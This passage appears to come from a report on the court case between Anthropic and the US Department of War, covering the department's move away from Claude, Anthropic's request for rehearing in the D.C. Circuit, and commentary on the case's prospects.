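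The department was already preparing to stop using Claude, as Vincent (2026) reported in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Later that month, Vincent reported that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States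 Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.
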